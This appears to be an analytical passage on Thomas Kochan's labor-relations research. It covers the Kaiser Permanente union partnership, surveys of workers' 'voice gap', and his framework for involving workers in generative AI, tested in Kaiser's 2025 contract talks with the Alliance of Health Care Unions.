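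*Healing Together* covers the partnership's first decade, describing the early gains and the two national negotiations but also how slowly partnership spread through the organization. For Kochan, the important result was that unions had gained influence over decisions that American law normally leaves to management. He wrote in 2010 that workers, managers and doctors at Kaiser discussed service quality and new technology together, which required the company to share information about costs, strategy and investment. In the terms of *Transformation*, the unions had reached the top level, and unions elsewhere had suffered badly from having no role there.

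### Does partnership weaken unions?

Many union activists thought the influence ran the other way. The California Nurses Association, with more than 18,000 nurses at Kaiser, refused to join the partnership. Altogether, six unions with about 27,000 employees stayed out. Early's *SEIU Civil War Puts Partnership in New Light* reported the association's view that working with management can compromise standards of patient care. Labor Notes' *Who Are the Partners in Kaiser Partnership?* was also skeptical, though the reviewer found useful information in the book "despite the authors' slant".

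The underlying worry is that sharing responsibility for management's goals could make it harder for a union to oppose management. A union leader who helped design a plan for shorter appointments will find it awkward to defend a nurse who says the appointments are now too short. Members may also conclude that the union works for the company, which would make it hard to call a strike. Partnership did not settle Kaiser's problems with care either. Capital & Main, a California news outlet, later reported repeated fines and labor conflict over Kaiser's mental health services.

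Early also pointed out that Kochan and his three co-authors on *Healing Together* had become paid consultants in 2001 to the Kaiser-financed trust that administered the partnership. Their paid role is a good reason to read their judgments with care, though it also helps explain how they could follow the partnership so closely.

Kochan replies to this criticism that partnership needs a strong union. In their 2009 policy paper, he and his coauthors argued that new work practices are more common and more effective where workers have a union, and that partnerships have to respect union rights. In his 2026 report on Kaiser, he likewise argued that workers need bargaining power as well as committees. The near-strike in 2021 partly supports him, because Kaiser's unions could still credibly threaten to strike after more than twenty years of partnership. It does not resolve the nurses' objection about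 care. Resolving that would require comparing similar hospitals inside and outside the partnership.

The partnership also failed to keep the unions together, and in 2018 they split into the Alliance of Health Care Unions and the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, which now negotiate separately. The Alliance's 2021 contract brought smaller raises than other Kaiser unions won in 2023, so its leaders entered the 2025 talks determined to make up the difference. Those talks also produced an agreement on AI.

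### Measuring the voice gap

Unlike Kaiser's workers, most American workers do not have a union, and Kochan returned to a question he had studied in the 1970s: how many of them would join one. In a 1977 national survey, 30 percent of nonunion workers said they would join a union if they could. The figure was 32 percent in the Dunlop Commission's 1994 survey. Kochan wrote in a 2010 paper that surveys from the 1990s and 2000s consistently showed 44 to 53 percent, but the commission's figure is below that range. Demand may well have risen, but probably later and less steadily than he suggested.

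He then ran a new national survey with Duanyi Yang, William Kimball and Erin Kelly, and the *ILR Review* published the results in 2019. Nearly half of the nonunion workers said they would vote for a union. The survey also asked workers how much say they ought to have on issues ranging from pay and benefits to new technology, and how much they actually had. Many reported having less say than they thought they should, a difference known as the voice gap.

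The voice gap is the difference between how much influence workers think they should have and how much they say they have, so it doesn't show how much influence they have. Suppose two warehouse workers have no influence over new scanners that time every task. One thinks she should have a lot and reports a large gap, while the other expects none and reports no gap. A company could therefore narrow the gap by giving workers more say or by teaching them to expect less. Anyone comparing workplaces needs to look at both answers as well as the difference.

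The union question has a different weakness. Workers who answer a survey have not been through an employer's campaign, so their answers show interest in unions but cannot predict how many elections unions would win. Estreicher had stressed that, in the 1990s figures, about 70 percent of nonunion workers did not want a conventional union.

Workers may also want more than one kind of voice. Kochan (2020) reported strong support for bargaining with single firms and across whole industries, and for advisory committees, a role in improving the workplace and employee seats on company boards. He concluded that the law should allow several forms of voice. He thus partly accepted what employers had said in the 1990s, that many workers want something other than a traditional union, but he wants the other forms in addition to stronger bargaining rights.

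*Worker Voice in Private Homes* (2025), which Kochan wrote with Luis Nuñez, Paulina Lopez Gonzalez and Yaminette Díaz-Linhart, applies the idea to domestic workers by measuring how much say they have. Federal labor law excludes them from bargaining rights, and many work alone in someone else's home, where a committee would make little sense. MIT Sloan's list of Kochan's publications also includes a forthcoming article in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations* that treats voice as part of job quality and examines whether a voice gap affects workers' attitudes and well-being.

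### The social contract and public offices

Kochan places all this work within a larger argument about a broken "social contract". From the mid-1940s through the 1970s, American wages rose roughly in line with productivity. After 1980 productivity kept growing, but ordinary workers' pay stagnated. He blames much of this on the decline of unions, and thinks pay will not catch up until workers can organize again. Trade and technology also changed greatly in those decades, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the stagnation the decline of unions caused.

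*Restoring the American Dream* (2005) turned the argument into an agenda for working families. *Shaping the Future of Work* (2021) describes itself as a handbook for a new social contract, which would give workers a say in decisions about technology before employers make them.

Kochan was president of the International Industrial Relations Research Association from 1992 to 1995 and of its American counterpart in 1999, and he chaired the MIT faculty from 2009 to 2011. The National Academy of Arbitrators elected him in 2009. In 2010 he led the formation of the Employment Policy Research Network, which opened its website in January 2011 with 100 researchers from 35 universities. The Labor and Employment Relations Association named its dissertation award after him in 2012. His resume lists an honorary doctorate from the University of Sydney in 2014 and lifetime achievement awards from the Aspen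 Institute in 2015 and the Labor and Employment Relations Association in 2016.

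## From car plants to generative AI

Kochan began writing about technology in the 1980s, when American carmakers were losing customers to Japanese rivals and General Motors was spending heavily on robots to catch up. MIT researchers were studying assembly plants around the world. For each plant, they compared the hours of labor per car, adjusted for differences such as the car's size, with the number of defects and the level of automation. Kochan and John Paul MacDuffie, then a doctoral student, drew on these comparisons in a 1988 paper.

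The most automated plants did not perform best. A highly automated GM plant in Michigan needed far more hours per car than NUMMI, a joint venture of GM and Toyota in California, and its cars had more defects. NUMMI had fewer robots. It had reopened a closed GM plant, rehired many of the old workers and recognized their union, but organized the work in Toyota's way, with small teams and few job titles. Toyota had also designed the car and trained the managers, so work practices do not explain the whole gap, but GM clearly could not close it with machines alone.

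Kochan was still using the example 35 years later. In *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) used a phrase from the car research, "giving wisdom to the machine", to describe the improvements that workers suggest while a technology is being introduced. A welder might notice that a robot misses its mark whenever the panels come from one supplier, a problem that the engineers who bought the robot could not have known about.

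In 1989 Kochan and John Chalykoff published a study of computer monitoring, a technology that workers had more reason to dislike. They surveyed Internal Revenue Service employees who collected overdue taxes by telephone while a computer system tracked their work. Employees who were unhappy with the monitoring tended to be less satisfied with their jobs and more inclined to leave. Monitoring bothered employees less when supervisors used it to give helpful feedback, though some objected to it regardless. The survey cannot rule out that some people disliked the monitoring because they already disliked their jobs. Still, the study fitted the argument of *Transformation*, because managers with the same system could use it in different ways.

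Kochan returned to technology as a member of the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future. For the task force, he wrote *Worker Voice, Representation, and Implications for Public Policies* (2020) and, with Anubhav Arora and Barbara Dyer, a case study on technology and work systems at Kaiser's Health Hubs. According to MIT Sloan's *Why Society Needs a Proactive AI Strategy*, he argued in a spring 2021 article in *AI Magazine* that AI's effects on society would depend on who took part in the main decisions about its design and use.

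### Four phases of worker involvement

MIT's president and provost invited Kochan and five colleagues to write about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The team finished the paper in December 2023, and MIT published it in 2024 in a collection of 25 papers on the technology's social effects.

They conducted more than 50 interviews, most in the fall of 2023. The interviewees included 22 AI developers and academic experts, more than 20 business leaders and eight labor leaders. Frontline workers were not among the groups, so the paper's evidence about what workers want comes mainly from union leaders and other people's surveys.

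Developers seldom consulted workers. One said "there's just no time" because companies wanted to launch their products as soon as possible. An investor said that the vast majority of the AI development they saw was meant to replace labor. Another expert described a colleague who had built a better tool for detecting breast cancer and could not understand why hospitals would not adopt it, since it could replace all the radiologists. The expert pointed out to her that the radiologists did not want to replace themselves.

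The team proposed a four-phase framework for involving workers in defining the problem, designing the technology and the work around it, training, and supporting people whose jobs change or disappear. Suppose an insurer's executives want AI to write letters faster. In the first phase, the claims clerks might explain that most delays come from hospitals sending incomplete files, not from writing letters. In the second, clerks and engineers would design a tool that flags missing documents and decide who then calls the hospital. In the third, the clerks would learn to use the tool on paid time. In the fourth, anyone the company no longer needed in claims would get retraining, another position or severance pay.

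American labor law gives unions the most leverage in the last of these phases, after the employer has decided what to buy. Kochan and his coauthors wanted workers involved earlier, while the employer could still choose a different tool or none. They looked to Germany and Scandinavia, where employers must consult elected works councils before introducing technology that affects the workforce.

They also thought generative AI was better suited to "bottom-up" use than earlier technologies. A hospital has to spend heavily on an electronic records system before nurses can use it, but anyone with a laptop or phone can try a chatbot. Some companies were already collecting ideas from staff or giving them an internal version of ChatGPT. Managers at one startup had feared that generative AI would distract from the main product, until an internal hackathon produced a marketing tool that the company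 later released.

Experiments by other researchers gave another reason to let workers experiment with the technology. In a large consulting firm, generative AI improved consultants' performance on a product development task by 40 percent and worsened it on a business problem by 23 percent. Someone has to find out which tasks the tool helps with, and the workers who do those tasks every day are well placed to notice. But they may be unable to put what they know into words, and may not want to if their employer could use it to eliminate their jobs. One labor representative therefore wanted employers to promise workers who experimented a share of the gains and another job if theirs was automated. This proposal repeats the mutual gains argument and makes the first phase depend on the fourth.

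The paper's weakest claim is that AI tools are more likely to augment workers than displace them when more groups help choose what the tools are for. The claim is plausible, and earlier research on factories and hospitals had found better results when end users took part. But the interviews could show only what people believed about generative AI, at a time when few companies had used it for long.

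### The Kaiser agreement

Kaiser Permanente's 2025 contract talks with the Alliance of Health Care Unions were the framework's first big test in bargaining. The alliance represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees. Kochan, Erin Kelly of MIT and Arrow Minster of San Francisco State University observed the talks on AI and published their report in July 2026.

Kochan helped shape the talks before he studied them. In the fall of 2024 he presented the four-phase framework to the Alliance's board. He suggested that the two sides consider using it, and that they form a special subgroup on AI to negotiate by the interest-based method. In December he gave the same presentation to a joint committee of Kaiser managers and union leaders, and the parties then formed the subgroup. In February 2025 he spoke at a conference of about 300 Alliance leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders, and helped run two workshops there.

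That April, an email from a Kaiser labor relations executive changed Kochan's role. The researchers could now observe the subgroup but not advise it, and they could not comment until there was a settlement. Kaiser and the Alliance would both see a draft of the report and could suggest changes. Kochan and his colleagues describe themselves as invited, independent observers from then on, except that Kochan repeated his presentation, at both sides' request, for subgroup members who had missed it. At least two of the researchers attended each session and compared notes at the end of the day. Their list of funders does not include Kaiser or the Alliance.

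The researchers disclosed all of this, but it limits what the case can show. These negotiators had heard Kochan's framework from him, so their agreement's resemblance to it is weak evidence that negotiators elsewhere would arrive at the same ideas. The researchers also sat in on the unions' private meetings but not management's, so they had to infer some of management's motives, as they acknowledged.

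### What "inception" meant

The subgroup had 17 representatives from each side and met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time. Its members heard from doctors, a work psychologist and a teachers' union official, among others. Some small groups used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort the two sides' interests into categories, and one had a chatbot write a poem about AI in healthcare.

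Job losses took up less time than one might expect, because the partnership's job security agreement still applied. The hardest argument was over when workers should become involved in a new technology. Union representatives wanted them involved "at inception". If Kaiser were considering software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's notes, that would mean involving workers when someone first asks whether note-taking is the problem worth solving. Some managers thought the earliest realistic time was after Kaiser had chosen the software and was planning how to introduce it.

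Managers had practical reasons for resisting early consultation. Some purchases were confidential or needed technical knowledge, and Kaiser's regions and departments made many decisions separately. When union members asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. One manager warned that nobody could define "inception" precisely, so a contract that promised consultation at inception would invite endless grievances. He may well have been right, but managers could also easily ignore a promise too vague to support a grievance. The union side answered that late consultation itself caused delays, because workers then discovered a system's flaws after Kaiser had paid for it.

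Managers and the unions also disagreed about overriding AI recommendations. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions. The unions, which represent many staff without licenses, wanted those workers' judgment protected too. Under the final text, AI is meant to support the judgment of clinicians and the "professional practice" of other staff, and people should be able to step in "as appropriate".

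### What the parties agreed

The agreement creates a national task force of five union and five management members to discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. The task force can share information about planned systems, recommend training and raise concerns about AI in hiring, performance evaluation or discipline. It can also recommend how technology is developed and implemented, but it cannot approve or stop a purchase. Kochan and colleagues urged Kaiser to appoint to the task force the executives who choose technology, few of whom had been in the subgroup.

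Kaiser's frontline unit-based teams are to supply ideas. Their training will cover innovation, and an improved database will let each team see what others have tried. For example, a pharmacy team might report that staff spend an hour a day clarifying prescriptions, and find that a team in another region had already tested a tool for it. The negotiators did not decide who would sort through ideas from thousands of teams. They considered the regional partnership councils but thought them too overloaded and uneven, and left the question to the task force.

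The union UNAC/UHCP has posted the text as Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025). The text promises that employee input will become part of the technology's life cycle, which "may include" problem identification and solution design, but it never uses the word "inception". Because of the word "may", Kaiser could argue that it had kept its promise by consulting workers only about implementation and training.

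Kaiser must notify the union of any new AI technology for tracking productivity or performance, "per local practice". Any dispute over this goes through the local contract's procedures. The notice requirement does not limit what Kaiser may monitor. Kochan and colleagues acknowledged that the preamble sets no clear, enforceable guardrails, and suggested that this might be because local contracts cover such protections.

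They also concluded that the parties could not have reached this result through traditional bargaining. That may be true of a commitment to keep consulting one another, though a single case without a comparison cannot establish it. But traditional bargaining has produced firmer limits elsewhere. After long strikes in 2023, Hollywood writers won a rule that studios cannot use AI in place of a credited and paid writer, and actors won the right to approve and be paid for digital replicas of themselves. A writer can point to a specific violation of the writers' rule, which would be much harder for a Kaiser worker who thinks management consulted her too late.

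The deal probably left out workers' share of the financial gains from AI as well. A November 2025 workshop summary by the MIT Sloan Health Systems Initiative (2025), apparently about the same deal, listed it among the issues still to be negotiated.

### Strikes and survival

The main bargaining committee approved the AI terms on August 22, 2025, but pay talks then broke down. In early October, Kaiser offered raises of 21.5 percent over four years, and the Alliance unions struck for five days that month. UNAC/UHCP, which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, struck again in early 2026. Kaiser gave up on a national settlement and moved the remaining issues to talks with each local union.

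Kochan and colleagues write that the second strike lasted four weeks and that Kaiser announced in February that it was leaving national bargaining. But according to Holmes and Peasnall's *Alliance union agreements ratified* (2026), a message to staff from two Kaiser executives, the strike lasted five weeks and Kaiser made the decision in January. In both accounts, the unions settled for the 21.5 percent that Kaiser had offered in October. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), step increases and other factors will bring average wage growth to 30 percent.

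The parties kept the AI terms and added them to each local contract. Kochan and colleagues praised the parties for this. Kaiser and the unions had agreed to discuss how to "reconstitute" their partnership, and Kochan and colleagues hoped that working together on AI might help repair it. The terms' survival shows that neither side thought them worth sacrificing in the fight over pay. They may also have been a small concession for Kaiser, since they require meetings, training and information but leave the final decisions with management.

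The delay disrupted the timetable. Regional councils were supposed to assign responsibility for the unit-based teams' new work by April 1, 2026, but Kaiser announced only on April 16 that members had ratified all 52 contracts. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, or by about mid-August.

Kochan and colleagues therefore had no results to report in July, and there has been little news since. In October, *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) named Kaiser as one of several health systems where workers were shaping AI investments and tool design. Neither Kaiser nor the Alliance appears to have announced that the task force exists, and no evaluation has come out.

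Call-center nurses at Kaiser, however, complained that AI and surveillance tools put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). These nurses may belong to the California Nurses Association, which had refused to join the partnership, so their complaints do not show that the new agreement has failed. But the complaints concern workplace surveillance, which Kochan and Chalykoff had studied in 1989 and on which the Kaiser agreement gives workers little more than notice.

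### Bargaining by state and sector

Few American employers have a partnership like Kaiser's, and most private-sector workers have no union to negotiate one. In an op-ed for the Center for State Labor Innovations, Kochan proposed that states set up sectoral bargaining, in which worker and employer representatives negotiate for a whole industry or region. According to MIT Sloan, the aim is to give workers a genuine voice in all phases of decisions about AI.

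A model state law from Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy shows one way such a system could work. Workers would petition a state board to recognize a sector, such as nursing homes. Their sectoral union would negotiate with the employers over pay, benefits and conditions, including AI, and the agreement would bind every employer in the sector. A nursing home that agreed to limits on monitoring would no longer have to worry about a competitor that refused them. The 2023 paper also noted that bargaining one employer at a time leaves little room to discuss a technology that whole industries buy from the same few vendors.

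Federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, limits what states can do. Courts have interpreted the National Labor Relations Act as barring states from regulating conduct that the act protects or prohibits, as well as conduct that Congress meant to leave to economic pressure between unions and employers. A state that created its own bargaining system for private nursing homes would probably face a challenge on both grounds. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Leveraging the Laboratories of Democracy to Empower Workers* separates reforms that states could adopt today from those that current law would preempt. It suggests that states could pass some of the preempted reforms now, to take effect only if the federal act is repealed or struck down.

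States have more freedom with workers the federal act does not cover. Ride-share companies treat their drivers as independent contractors, who have no bargaining rights under the act. In October 2024 Kochan publicly supported a Massachusetts ballot measure to let these drivers unionize, and voters approved it the next month. States can also generally set minimum standards for everyone, so a law requiring employers to disclose AI monitoring would probably hold up better in court than a new bargaining system. But it would give workers less say, because legislators would decide what employers had to disclose.

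Kochan judges a technology largely by how people decide to use it. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026), three other MIT scholars, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, defined "pro-worker" AI by its effect on the value of human skills. The two tests can give different results. If hospital executives, without consulting anyone, buy a tool that lets technicians do more expert work, the technicians' skills become more valuable even though they had no say. If a union helps choose software that replaces the hospital's schedulers and negotiates good severance pay for them, the workers have had a say, but the schedulers' skills lose value.
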